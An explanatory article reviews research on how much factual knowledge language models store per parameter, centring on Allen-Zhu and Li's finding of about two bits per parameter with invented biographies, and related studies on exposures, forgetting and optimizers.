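# How many bits of knowledge language models store per parameter

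## What is a bit of knowledge, and how could a model store one?

A language model is a neural network that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. Such a model can complete "The capital of France is" correctly without looking anything up, so the network must contain some trace of the fact. Researchers who study knowledge capacity try to measure how much factual material a network of a given size can hold. They usually express the answer in bits per parameter, and the figure they quote most often is about two.

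A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Models range from about a million parameters in small research models to more than a trillion in the largest open ones. The parameters start at random values. During training, a program feeds the network text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next. The network acquires facts through these adjustments, not by having someone enter them directly. If sentences about the French capital appear often enough, the adjustments add up to parameters that give "Paris" a high probability after words such as "The capital of France is".

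Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Training software normally uses the natural logarithm, so the loss is in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats into bits.

### Loss as the length of a code

A bit is the information needed to pick one of two equally likely options. Picking one of four takes two bits, one of sixteen takes four, and one of K equally likely options takes log2 K. When K is not a power of two, the result is not a whole number. Picking one city out of 200, for example, takes about 7.6 bits, which is the average per choice when many such choices are encoded together.

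When options are not equally likely, one with probability p takes −log2 p bits to record, so likely options take fewer bits than unlikely ones. This is the same expression as the training loss. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that any model that predicts text can also compress it, and that better predictions produce shorter compressed files.

The method is arithmetic coding. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. She keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. She then sends a short binary fraction that falls inside the final segment. The receiver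 uses the same model to make the same divisions and recovers the text without error. The final segment's width, w, is the product of the probabilities the model gave the tokens in the text, and identifying that segment takes about −log2 w bits, which is the loss summed over the text.

For example, if a person's birth date is equally likely to be any of 67,200 dates, a model with no information about the person can do no better than give each date a probability of 1 in 67,200. Sending the right date then takes about 16 bits. If training raises the probability of the right date to one half, sending it takes one bit. The other 15 bits don't need to be sent because the receiver's model already stores them.

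This accounting works only for someone who already has the model, and the model is large. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. When they included the model's parameters in the compressed size, at two bytes each, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original.

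A short code for ordinary prose also doesn't show how many facts a model's parameters hold. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collected newly published text that was unlikely to be in the models' training data. The best of the larger models it compared could still compress English encyclopedia articles to about 7% of their original size. Much of that saving must come from grammar, stock phrasing and the usual form of such articles. Counting knowledge requires text whose facts can be separated from everything else and contain an exactly known number of bits.

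### The information in an invented person

In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled training experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) build such text from scratch. Their unit is the knowledge tuple, a fact written as (name, attribute, value), for instance (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). A program makes up people by drawing each attribute independently at random, with every value equally likely, and then turns the tuples into short English biographies. Because the researchers set the number of possible values, they can calculate exactly how much information a person's attributes contain.

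| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (shown by the pronoun) | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| All together | about 212 trillion | 47.6 |

Multiplying the possibilities and taking the logarithm gives the same total as adding up the bits. A hundred thousand such people come to about 4.8 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. This leaves out their names, which also carry information because the program draws them at random from a pool of 160 million.

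Each biography also mentions the city where the person works, but the table omits it because it adds zero bits per person. The employer's headquarters determine the city, so a model that has stored each person's employer needs only one list matching employers to cities.

We can then measure what a trained model knows by subtracting its remaining loss from the total information in the facts. If the remaining loss on one person's attributes adds up to 7.6 bits, the model has supplied 40 of the 47.6. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that the loss should be summed only over the tokens that carry the facts. For example, a biography may name a university in a sentence about receiving mentorship and guidance from the faculty. A model can predict the words about mentorship by learning a sentence template, so including them would make the measurement less accurate.

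### Why the facts have to be random and invented

It is hard to measure how many bits a real fact takes to store, because many real facts are partly guessable. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the example of the year an institution was founded. Stored as an arbitrary computer integer, the year would take 32 bits, but almost all the years one would ask about fall between 1500 and the present, and picking one year out of some 500 takes about 9 bits. A model that knows which centuries produced many universities could use fewer. A person's native language may need almost no storage if the model can guess it from the name. With real data, then, nobody can tell how much of a correct answer was stored and how much was guessed. Facts drawn uniformly at random avoid this problem because they have no pattern to exploit.

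Inventing the people also lets the experimenter control how often each fact appears in the training data, because no web page already mentions them.

There is also a more theoretical reason for randomness. For any fixed collection of facts, an engineer could write it into the code that defines the network. The model would then have perfect recall with no adjustable parameters, and hence an infinite number of bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore state their theorem about an average over randomly drawn datasets. If the architecture is fixed before the draw, the code cannot contain the answers, so whatever the model reproduces has to be in the parameters.

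The simplest version of the argument uses counting. If there are N facts, each with T equally likely values, there are T^N possible datasets. A model that can recall any of them perfectly needs a different parameter setting for each, because two datasets with the same setting would produce the same answers. The model therefore needs at least T^N possible settings, which takes at least N log2 T bits. For example, storing the birth cities of 1,000 people, with 200 equally likely cities for each person, takes about 7,644 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that requires at least 956 parameters.

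A parameter cannot hold more bits of knowledge than the number of bits used to store it, so an 8-bit parameter holds at most 8. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this limit that also covers imperfect recall, with the loss measuring the imperfection. Real models may fall well short of the limit, because the same parameters must also carry out the computation that retrieves a fact and fits it into a sentence, and because training adjusts them in small steps, with no guarantee of reaching an efficient setting. Only experiments can show how close models get.

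### Reciting a sentence and answering a question

A low loss on a biography shows that a model can continue the text, but not that it can use the facts in it. In an earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a model can continue biographies and still be almost completely unable to use the facts in them. For example, it may correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fail to answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in.

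They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one fixed text per person. The models learned to predict the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Average accuracy was 9.7%, and most of that came from birth dates, which always came right after the name in these texts. Larger models and more passes over the data did not help. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the same test rose to 96.6%.

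To see why, they used a simple classifier to predict the employer from the network's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding sentences together. After the model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer before the biography had mentioned any attribute, so the model had attached the employer to the person's name.

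This result complicates the bit count because a model that can only recite still has a low loss, so the subtraction described above counts all the facts as stored. Allen-Zhu and Li vary the wording and order of the biographies throughout their main 2024 capacity experiments, and they separately check that the models can answer questions about the facts they have stored.

### The earlier approach: closed-book question answering

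Researchers tested models on facts before anyone measured their knowledge in bits. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called LAMA, which turns facts from Wikidata and other collections into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether a model ranks the right word first. The strongest model tested, the larger version of Google's BERT with 340 million parameters, filled the gap correctly for 32.3% of the facts in the main Wikidata set. This seemed impressive because nobody had built BERT as a database.

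A year later, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked Google's T5 models ordinary questions without giving them documents to consult, a task they called closed-book question answering. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of pub-quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion. Bigger models evidently held more knowledge, but the percentage of quiz questions answered correctly doesn't measure that knowledge in bits or any other unit of information.

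Guessing is one obstacle to measuring how much a model has stored. On the Wikidata facts in LAMA, a rule that always gives the most frequent answer for each type of question scores 22.0%, about two thirds of BERT's score, even though it stores nothing about any individual subject. On birth dates, where guessing helps little, BERT scored 1.4%.

The wording of the question matters too. Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound, because a different template for the same fact can bring out an answer that the original missed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reviews work that got markedly better scores from BERT models by asking in several ways. Automatic marking also introduces errors. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were. The rest were right answers phrased differently, correct answers missing from the answer key,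 or answers to questions that had no definite answer. Correcting for this raised the same model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

These tests can still be useful for comparing models, and researchers still use them that way. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that LAMA accuracy drops from 34.7% to 3.9% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model trains on anonymised text, a difference far too large for phrasing to explain.

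Converting a quiz score into bits would also require the information content of each question and a way to estimate what the model has stored beyond the few thousand facts tested. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the difficulty with two versions of Meta's LLaMA. The one with 70 billion parameters scores 63.6% on a set of world-knowledge tests, 1.3 times the 48.9% scored by the one with 7 billion. The larger model, with ten times the parameters, may still hold more than 1.3 times the knowledge. The smaller model may already have the well-known facts that quizzes tend to cover, in which case most of what the larger one has gained would be obscure material that hardly appears in the tests.

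## How was the figure of two bits per parameter obtained?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained many small models on facts about invented people, used each model's loss to calculate how many bits it must have stored, and divided that by its number of parameters. They released the work in April 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The conference version is an extended abstract that omits the technical details, although they note that the full paper went through the conference's review.

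### Four datasets

Three of the four datasets contain biographies of the kind already described and differ only in their wording. In the main one, a program writes a new biography each time a person comes up in training. It picks one of 50 templates for each of six sentences, then shuffles the sentences. This allows about 11 trillion different biographies per person (50^6 × 6!), so a model is almost never trained on the same text twice.

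The second dataset has one fixed biography per person, repeated throughout training. For the third, Llama 2 generated 40 biographies of each person from prompts that encouraged variety. These are closer to real prose and contain irrelevant details that Llama 2 added. For a million people, they total 22 gigabytes, about the size of Wikipedia's text.

The fourth dataset is more abstract. Each person has a set of numbered IDs in place of a birthday or a university, in sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is" followed by a string of arbitrary tokens. The researchers can adjust five quantities:

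- K, the number of attributes per person
- C, the number of chunks in each value (a birth date would have three: month, day and year)
- L, the length of each chunk in tokens
- D, the number of different strings that may appear as a chunk
- T, the number of different tokens from which the strings are built

Most of these quantities are fixed in real biographies. The abstract dataset let the researchers vary them and check whether a model stores values less efficiently when they are longer or come from a longer list.

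### The models and their training

The models use the architecture of GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019. The researchers replaced its method of encoding each token's position in the text with a newer one, rotary embeddings, and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The models range from about 1 million to 500 million parameters, and from wide networks with two layers to deep ones with 28.

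The parameter count leaves out part of the embedding table, which holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, but the biographies use only 3,275 of them, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count the vectors for the rest. GPT-2 small, usually listed at 124 million parameters, therefore counts as 88 million. This is reasonable, since the unused vectors have no facts to represent, but it raises the number of bits per parameter. If GPT-2 small stored two bits per parameter by their count, it would store about 1.4 by the usual one. The difference shrinks in larger models, where the embedding table is a smaller share of the total.

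Every person's facts appear 1000 times during training. Allen-Zhu and Li call this 1000 exposures, to distinguish it from 1000 passes over the data. The fixed biographies require 1000 passes, but those written by Llama 2 require only 25, because each pass contains 40 versions of each. In the main dataset, 1000 exposures take less than one pass, because the program keeps producing new text. Similarly, a single pass over Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1000 times. With only 100 exposures, the peak drops to about one bit per parameter.

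The main experiments used between 10,000 and 10 million invented people. For 10 million, training took about a million steps, each on 1,536 windows of 512 tokens, for a total of nearly 800 billion tokens. That run took eight and a half days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Allen-Zhu and Li saw no need for a larger set of invented data and used their computing time for other comparisons.

### From the loss to a minimum number of bits

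The calculation uses only the loss on names and attribute values. It sums this loss over the tokens instead of averaging it, because the probability of a whole name or value is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The average loss per token would also depend on how the tokenizer splits text. GPT-2's tokenizer can treat a year such as 1991 as one token, while Llama's splits it into four digits. Suppose a model gives equal probability to each of 200 possible birth years. Its total loss on the year is 7.6 bits with either tokenizer, but its average loss per token is 7.6 bits with GPT-2's and 1.9 bits with Llama's. The model would seem to have learned much more with Llama's tokenizer, although it has stored no information about the year in either case.

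A model needs storage to reach a low loss. The counting argument for perfect recall, in which every possible dataset needs its own parameter setting, extends to a model that gives the right answers a probability below 1. Suppose a program draws one of Q equally likely values. If the parameters were fixed before the draw, the model would give the right value an average probability of 1/Q, however it divided probability among the values. Training chooses the parameters after the draw, but with only W possible settings, even the best choice cannot raise that average above W/Q. A model that gives the right value a probability of p on average therefore needs at least p × Q settings, which takes log2(p × Q) bits.

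If there are 200 possible birth cities, a model needs to store log2 200, or 7.6, bits to give the right one a probability of 1. It needs 6.6 bits to give the right city a probability of one half, and none to give it a probability of 1 in 200. Allen-Zhu and Li do this calculation for every random choice that went into a dataset and add up the results, which gives a sum with three terms.

The first term covers the names. The program chose them from 160 million possibilities, and a model has to store those choices to predict them. No model can have zero loss on the names, because the biographies come in random order. With a million people, the best possible loss is log2 of a million, or 19.9 bits per name. A model that gave all 160 million possible names equal probability would have a loss of 27.3 bits. The difference, 7.3 bits per person, is the information needed to specify who is in the dataset.

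The second term covers the attribute values that belong to each name.

The third covers the list of permitted values. In the abstract dataset, the program draws this list at random before it assigns any values. For example, a vocabulary of 20 tokens allows 3.2 million strings of length five. If only 1,000 of them may appear, a model that has learned the list needs less information to identify each person's value, but it must also store the list. Under the formula, this takes log2(3,200), or 11.6 bits, for each permitted string. Everyone in the dataset shares one list, so the bits needed to store it matter most when the strings are long and there are few people.

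In most of the abstract experiments, the values account for most of the bits, but in some the names or the lists make up a substantial part. Leaving either out would make those models look less efficient than they are. For the biographies, however, Allen-Zhu and Li drop the third term, which makes the count slightly too low. They treat the names of the 300 universities, for instance, as already known to the model.

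The total is a lower bound on the information the parameters hold, because they also encode sentence templates and the mechanisms for producing text, which the calculation ignores. It is close to exact as a measure of the facts alone, since a perfect record of the same names and values would need almost the same number of bits.

### The capacity ratio

For the biographies, the capacity ratio is

R = [N × log2(N0 / e^p1) + N × log2(S0 / e^p2)] / P

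N is the number of people in the dataset and P is the number of parameters. N0 is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S0 is the number of possible combinations of attributes, about 212 trillion. The model's remaining loss is p1 on a person's name and p2 on all of that person's attributes. Both losses are summed over tokens, averaged over people and measured in nats, which is why e appears in the formula. If the model predicts all the attributes perfectly, p2 is zero and the second term is the full 47.6 bits per person.

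Setting both losses to their lowest possible values gives the maximum ratio for a given model and dataset:

Rmax = [N × log2(N0 / N) + N × log2 S0] / P

For a million people, N0 / N is 160, so each name takes 7.3 bits and each person takes 54.9 with the attributes included. The whole dataset contains about 55 million bits. A model storing two bits per parameter would need about 27 million parameters to hold it. Each name requires fewer bits as the dataset grows, because the dataset then includes more of the possible names and there is less to learn, per name, about which ones are in it.

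| People | Bits per name | Bits per person, with attributes | Total bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 million | 2.9 million |
| 1 million | 7.3 | 54.9 | 55 million | 27 million |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 51.6 | 516 million | 258 million |

A single training run is a poor measure of capacity unless the model and the dataset are well matched in size. A model with 100 million parameters that learned all the facts about a million people would store only 0.55 bits per parameter, because the dataset held nothing more to learn. A model with 20 million parameters would need to store 2.75 bits per parameter to learn the same facts. If it finished training with 12.9 bits of avoidable loss per person, it would have stored 42 of the 54.9 bits about each person, or 42 million bits altogether, which is 2.1 bits per parameter. To find the limit, Allen-Zhu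 and Li trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and looked for the most bits stored per parameter.

### Two bits at the peak

Their main result, for the freshly written biographies at 1000 exposures, has three parts:

- The peak capacity ratio is consistently at least 2.
- Models learn the facts almost perfectly whenever the dataset contains no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.
- No model has a ratio above 2.3.

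The first part could be misleading on its own, because a single unusually successful model could produce a high peak. The second part rules this out and also gives a practical rule for choosing a model's size. Dividing the number of bits in a dataset by 1.8 gives a large enough number of parameters, about 30 million for the million people above. The third part suggests a ceiling, but this ceiling was observed in trained models, and the theorem would allow a 16-bit parameter to store several times as many bits.

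The shape of the network made little difference, except that single-layer models did slightly worse. With 1000 exposures, the result also depended little on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The figure of two bits per parameter is therefore unlikely to be a product of careful tuning.

The evidence that models store no more than about two bits per parameter covers a narrower range of sizes than the evidence that they can reach two. To save computing time, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model for each dataset of 2 million people or more, and they chose its size so that the data contained about two bits per parameter. For 10 million people, they used a 20-layer network with about 255 million parameters, by their way of counting. Those biographies contain 516 million bits, so the model could not have exceeded 2.02 bits per parameter whatever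 its true capacity. Such a run can show that a larger model reaches about two bits per parameter, but not whether it could store more. In the biography experiments with 1000 exposures, the only models that had enough data to exceed 2.3 bits per parameter and did not were those with fewer than about 24 million parameters.

### Other wording and other kinds of fact

The figure of two bits per parameter held for more than one style of biography. Peak ratios for the fixed biographies and for those written by Llama 2 were slightly below the main result, but still about two.

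Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the small loss of capacity with fixed biographies to the model memorising the wording of each one. When the wording keeps changing, there is no particular text to memorise. With the biographies written by Llama 2, the model probably loses some capacity to the irrelevant details that differ between versions. Even so, 40 versions of a biography did not require a noticeably larger model, because the facts are the same in every version and a model can store them once.

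In the abstract dataset, the researchers tried values of up to 50 for K, C and L, between 10 and 10,000 for D, and between 20 and 40,000 for T. The peak was at least two bits per parameter in every setting. This is stronger evidence than the biographies provide, because the facts differ much more between settings. A person may have one short ID from a list of ten, or dozens of long ones. The number of facts a model can hold therefore varies widely, while the number of bits per parameter stays about the same.

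A separate group repeated the biography test in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, again for 1000 exposures, and also found about two bits per parameter. They mainly studied looped models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. Looping four times added computation but no parameters, and it did not increase the number of bits stored.

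Allen-Zhu and Li estimated the two bits from the loss of models trained at ordinary precision. They then quantized those models, storing each parameter with fewer bits, to see whether they still retained the facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which reports a higher figure, incorrectly describes the two bits as an estimate made via quantization.

### Can the models answer questions about what they store?

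The bit count doesn't show whether a model can use the facts it stores. Models trained on the fixed biographies also store about two bits per parameter, but Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments showed that such models can answer almost no questions about those facts.

The researchers therefore tested the models trained on the main dataset in two ways. First, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence from its training text, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly. Second, they used the question test from their earlier work, in which they trained the model further on questions and answers about half of the people and then asked it about the other half. The extra training could teach the model how to answer a question about a birthday, but it could not provide the other half's birthdays, because each one was drawn independently at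 random. Any accuracy above chance had to come from the biographies.

Most models were about as accurate on questions as on recitation. The exceptions were models right at the limit of their capacity, whose total accuracy was about 1.2 times lower on questions.

This supports the claim that models can use the facts they store, with some qualifications. The comparison measures correct answers rather than bits, and a model can have enough partial information about a birthday to make the right date far more probable than the others, yet still answer wrongly. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the extractable bits could also be calculated, but they don't report them. The drop also occurs in exactly the models that reach two bits per parameter, so questioning a full model retrieves somewhat fewer facts than recitation suggests.

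The questions were also asked under favourable conditions. The further training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The researchers tried corrections of several sizes for the different models and reported the best results. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model stores the information at all, but someone who questions a model without such training may get less out of it.

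### English Wikipedia and textbooks in 7 billion parameters

At two bits each, 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li state in the abstract of the 2024 version that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. In the conference version, they omit the comparison from the abstract but keep it as a remark in the introduction. In their conference slides, they word it as a prediction about a "sufficiently trained" model.

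The figure of 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model is extrapolated from models at most one fourteenth that size. The amount of knowledge in the books and articles it is compared with is much less certain. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in February 2024. For textbooks, Allen-Zhu and Li used the catalogues of three large publishers, Pearson, Wiley and McGraw Hill, which together list fewer than about 95,000 titles, many of them overlapping. They assumed that 100,000 books of 160,000 words each would cover everything, which makes 16 billion words. They write that they "believe" the combined 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they give no measurement or calculation to support this.

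The belief is correct only if the text contains less than 0.68 bits of knowledge per word on average. As a rough comparison, the sample invented biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print has 54 words and conveys 47.6 bits about the person's attributes, or 0.88 bits per word, even though much of it is padding. At that density, 20.5 billion words would contain about 18 billion bits, more than the model can store.

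Real text could contain more or less knowledge per word than the biographies. Textbooks repeat the same material, much of which is also in Wikipedia, and many real facts can be partly guessed from others, so a model has fewer bits to store. But a dense encyclopedia article may pack more facts into a sentence than the biographies do. The claim is safer for Wikipedia alone, which would have to contain more than 3.1 bits of knowledge per word to exceed 14 billion bits.

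The two-bit figure applies to facts that appear 1000 times in a model's training data, but many facts in Wikipedia appear there only once or twice. Repeating all 20.5 billion words 1000 times would mean training on 20.5 trillion words. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* lists training totals of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, two recent models with 8 billion parameters. A developer could therefore train a model on that much text, but it would take up most or all of a normal training run and leave little room for computer code, other languages or ordinary web pages. Mixing in such material might also slow the learning of the facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li found when they added large amounts of junk data.

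Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is more than 140 times as many parameters as in the previous estimate. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because they assume different amounts of training and concern different facts, which in Lu and colleagues' work were real instead of random.

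## How often must a fact be seen before it is stored?

Models store about two bits per parameter when every fact appears 1000 times in their training. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced this to 100 exposures, with the same kind of biographies and the same range of model sizes, the peak fell to about one bit per parameter. Two bits is therefore a ceiling that models approach only after long training. One bit is closer to what a model stores about moderately rare facts, but even that may be too high, because every fact in this experiment was equally common and the models trained only on biographies. In ordinary training data, a rare fact competes with more common facts and much unrelated text.

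Cutting the number of exposures tenfold reduces capacity by only about half, so a larger model with fewer exposures can learn a fixed set of facts with less computation. Storing the biographies of a million people, which contain 55 million bits, takes about 30 million parameters at 1000 exposures and about 60 million at 100. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so training the larger model takes about a fifth as much. But the larger model needs more computation each time it is used.

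### Repeating a fact and rewording it

A developer can give a model more exposures to a fact by repeating the same text or rewording it. Rewording did not lower capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so they conclude that developers can use a language model to rewrite training data.

Rewording also makes the facts easier to use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After training on repeated statements of a fact, the models often gave only approximately correct answers to questions that required applying it. Training on varied examples produced more exact answers.

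### Real facts from company records and Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity with real facts. Their main source was a table of 10 million Chinese companies with 22 fields, including founding date, legal representative, registered capital and longitude. Each training example named one company and one attribute in a short sentence, and the model had to produce the value. A fact counted as memorised only if the answer matched exactly.

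They define a model's fact capacity, measured in facts rather than bits, as the largest number of facts it can learn while still recalling more than 95% of them. To find it, they trained the same model on random samples of different sizes and looked for the largest sample on which recall was between 95% and 96%.

This capacity grew linearly with size for models with 30 million to 500 million parameters. Lu and colleagues measured size without the embedding table, which makes a large difference for small models. The 30-million-parameter model has only 1.3 million parameters outside the table, compared with 308 million for the 500-million-parameter model. A line fitted to the smaller models correctly predicted the capacity of the largest, which had eight times as many non-embedding parameters as any model used for the fit. The growth was linear after 50 and 200 passes over the company facts,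 and after 100 passes over facts from Wikidata.

Each pass showed the model each fact once, so passes and exposures are the same here. Capacity rose quickly at first and then levelled off, following the formula

C = C* − α × e^(−β × E)

C is the capacity after E passes, C* is the limit it approaches, and α and β are constants fitted to the model's results. Each additional pass closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between C and C*. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing to the required accuracy. After around 1000 passes, capacity no longer grew noticeably, which suggests that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for 1000 exposures is close to the maximum.

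From the line for Wikidata, Lu and colleagues estimate that memorising all of its roughly 15 billion triples in 100 passes would take about 1000 billion non-embedding parameters, or 67 for each triple. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Capacity keeps growing linearly up to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested.
- The remaining triples are about as hard to learn as those in the samples, and the model has to learn each one separately.
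- Training stops at 100 passes. Capacity is still rising at that point, so a smaller model might be enough with longer training.
- The model learns nothing else. When Lu and colleagues mixed in examples of two language tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, the model recalled fewer facts.

It also covers each fact in only one direction. A model that can name a company's legal representative may be unable to name the company when given the representative. Lu and colleagues found that learning both directions used as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. But closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared capacity.

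The 67 parameters per triple cannot be converted into bits per parameter, because nobody knows how many bits a typical triple contains. Some correct answers are also guesses. A model with 500 million parameters learned 4.3 million company facts perfectly, but it gave the right answer for about 30% of facts about companies it had never seen. A company's name may include its city, for example, which narrows down its longitude.

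These experiments also qualify the result on rewording. Lu and colleagues normally used one sentence template per attribute. When they used 32 for the same 200,000 facts, recall of some attributes fell, in the worst case to 75% of its level with one template. They consider this a small effect, but a small model may need some of its limited capacity to recognise many versions of the same request.

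### The delay before recall begins

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a model with 44 million non-embedding parameters learns facts over the course of training. Average capacity after a given number of exposures doesn't show this process. The standard run used 64,000 invented people with six attributes each, and the model saw about 32 biographies of each person. The tests for each person used sentence templates the model had not seen used for that person, so it could not answer by repeating memorised sentences.

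Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned which values were possible, such as which cities could appear as birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued for some time at the level of an ideal model that has learned these values but nothing about any individual. It began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. One possible reason is that the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that a birthplace belongs to that person. With more people, this takes longer.

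Zucchet and colleagues also found a mechanical reason for the plateau. To predict a birthplace, the network must draw on the person's name earlier in the sentence through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Until the right attention patterns develop, errors on the birthplace mostly cause adjustments in the wrong places. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch but gave it the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

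Lack of room cannot explain the delay. The attributes of all 64,000 people contain about 3.8 million bits, less than 0.1 bit per parameter.

### Why it helps if some people are common

The plateau is shorter when some people appear in the training data more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the chance of seeing the person at rank i proportional to i^(−a). Everyone is equally common when a is 0, and the top person appears 100 times as often as the hundredth when a is 1. The plateau was shortest when a was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Seeing some people often lets the model develop the attention patterns early, and it can then use the same patterns for everyone else.

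However, an uneven distribution slows learning about the people who appear least often. It therefore helps most when training is short or the population is large, because the plateau would otherwise take up much of the run.

Changing the distribution during training worked better. In one experiment with 128,000 people, the model trained first on a subset and then on everyone equally, and it reached 94.9% accuracy with an average of 16 biographies per person. By comparison, a model trained for equally long on only 83,000 people got 97.7% of their attributes right, which would be 63.3% across all 128,000.

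Each person appeared only about 25 times in the comparison run, far fewer than the 100 or 1000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The difference is less surprising because the model, at two bits per parameter, had room for more than ten times the information in the biographies. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends partly on how much else the model has to store.

Ordinary text may require more repetition. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelling off at around 1000. This curve may not apply to questions without answer options, because *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models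 become able to recognise a fact and to recall it at different points in training.

### Forgetting between exposures

A model can also forget a fact after learning it. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, which found that each time a model sees a fact, the probability of the right answer rises slightly, then fades until the model sees the fact again. If the fact is rare, most of each gain may be lost in between.

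*LMEnt* (2025) describes the same turnover on a larger scale. It compared what a model knew at intervals of 20,000 training steps and found that the model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training. The model recalled frequent facts better. This turnover makes it hard to define when a model "learns" a fact, and *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) instead measures recall as a function of how many times the fact has appeared in training.

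Lu and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a model on one kind of fact and then only on another. After learning who wrote each of 200,000 books, the model recalled 76.1% of the authors. After further training on the longitudes of 200,000 companies, it recalled none of the authors. Ordinary training mixes its material more evenly, but a fact that appears only near the beginning may be forgotten in a similar way.

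### Does the optimizer change how well a model learns rare facts?

The optimizer is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li, Lu and colleagues, and Zucchet and colleagues all used AdamW, a version of the popular optimizer Adam. A model trained with another optimizer might need fewer exposures to store a fact.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested this with a 160-million-parameter model and questions about 32,768 invented people. The most common person had 196,608 question-and-answer pairs in the training data, while each of the 16,384 rarest had six. Training with Adam, the newer optimizer Muon or the simpler stochastic gradient descent gave nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. Adam did better than gradient descent on the rare people, and Muon did substantially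 better than Adam.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the optimizers update a matrix of parameters. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon breaks the matrix's proposed update into independent directions and gives them all about the same strength. Common facts would otherwise dominate the update, so equalizing the directions leaves more of each step for rare ones. In a simplified one-layer model, they prove that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well if the facts have unrelated internal representations. In the same model, how well Adam learns rare facts depends on what those representations are.

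This is evidence that models learn rare facts faster with Muon, but not that Muon increases their capacity. If each person's attributes contain about 50 bits, the whole dataset needs only about 0.01 bits per parameter. The model trained with Adam had plenty of room for the rare people's attributes and still learned them less well.

### Not yet learned, or no room left?

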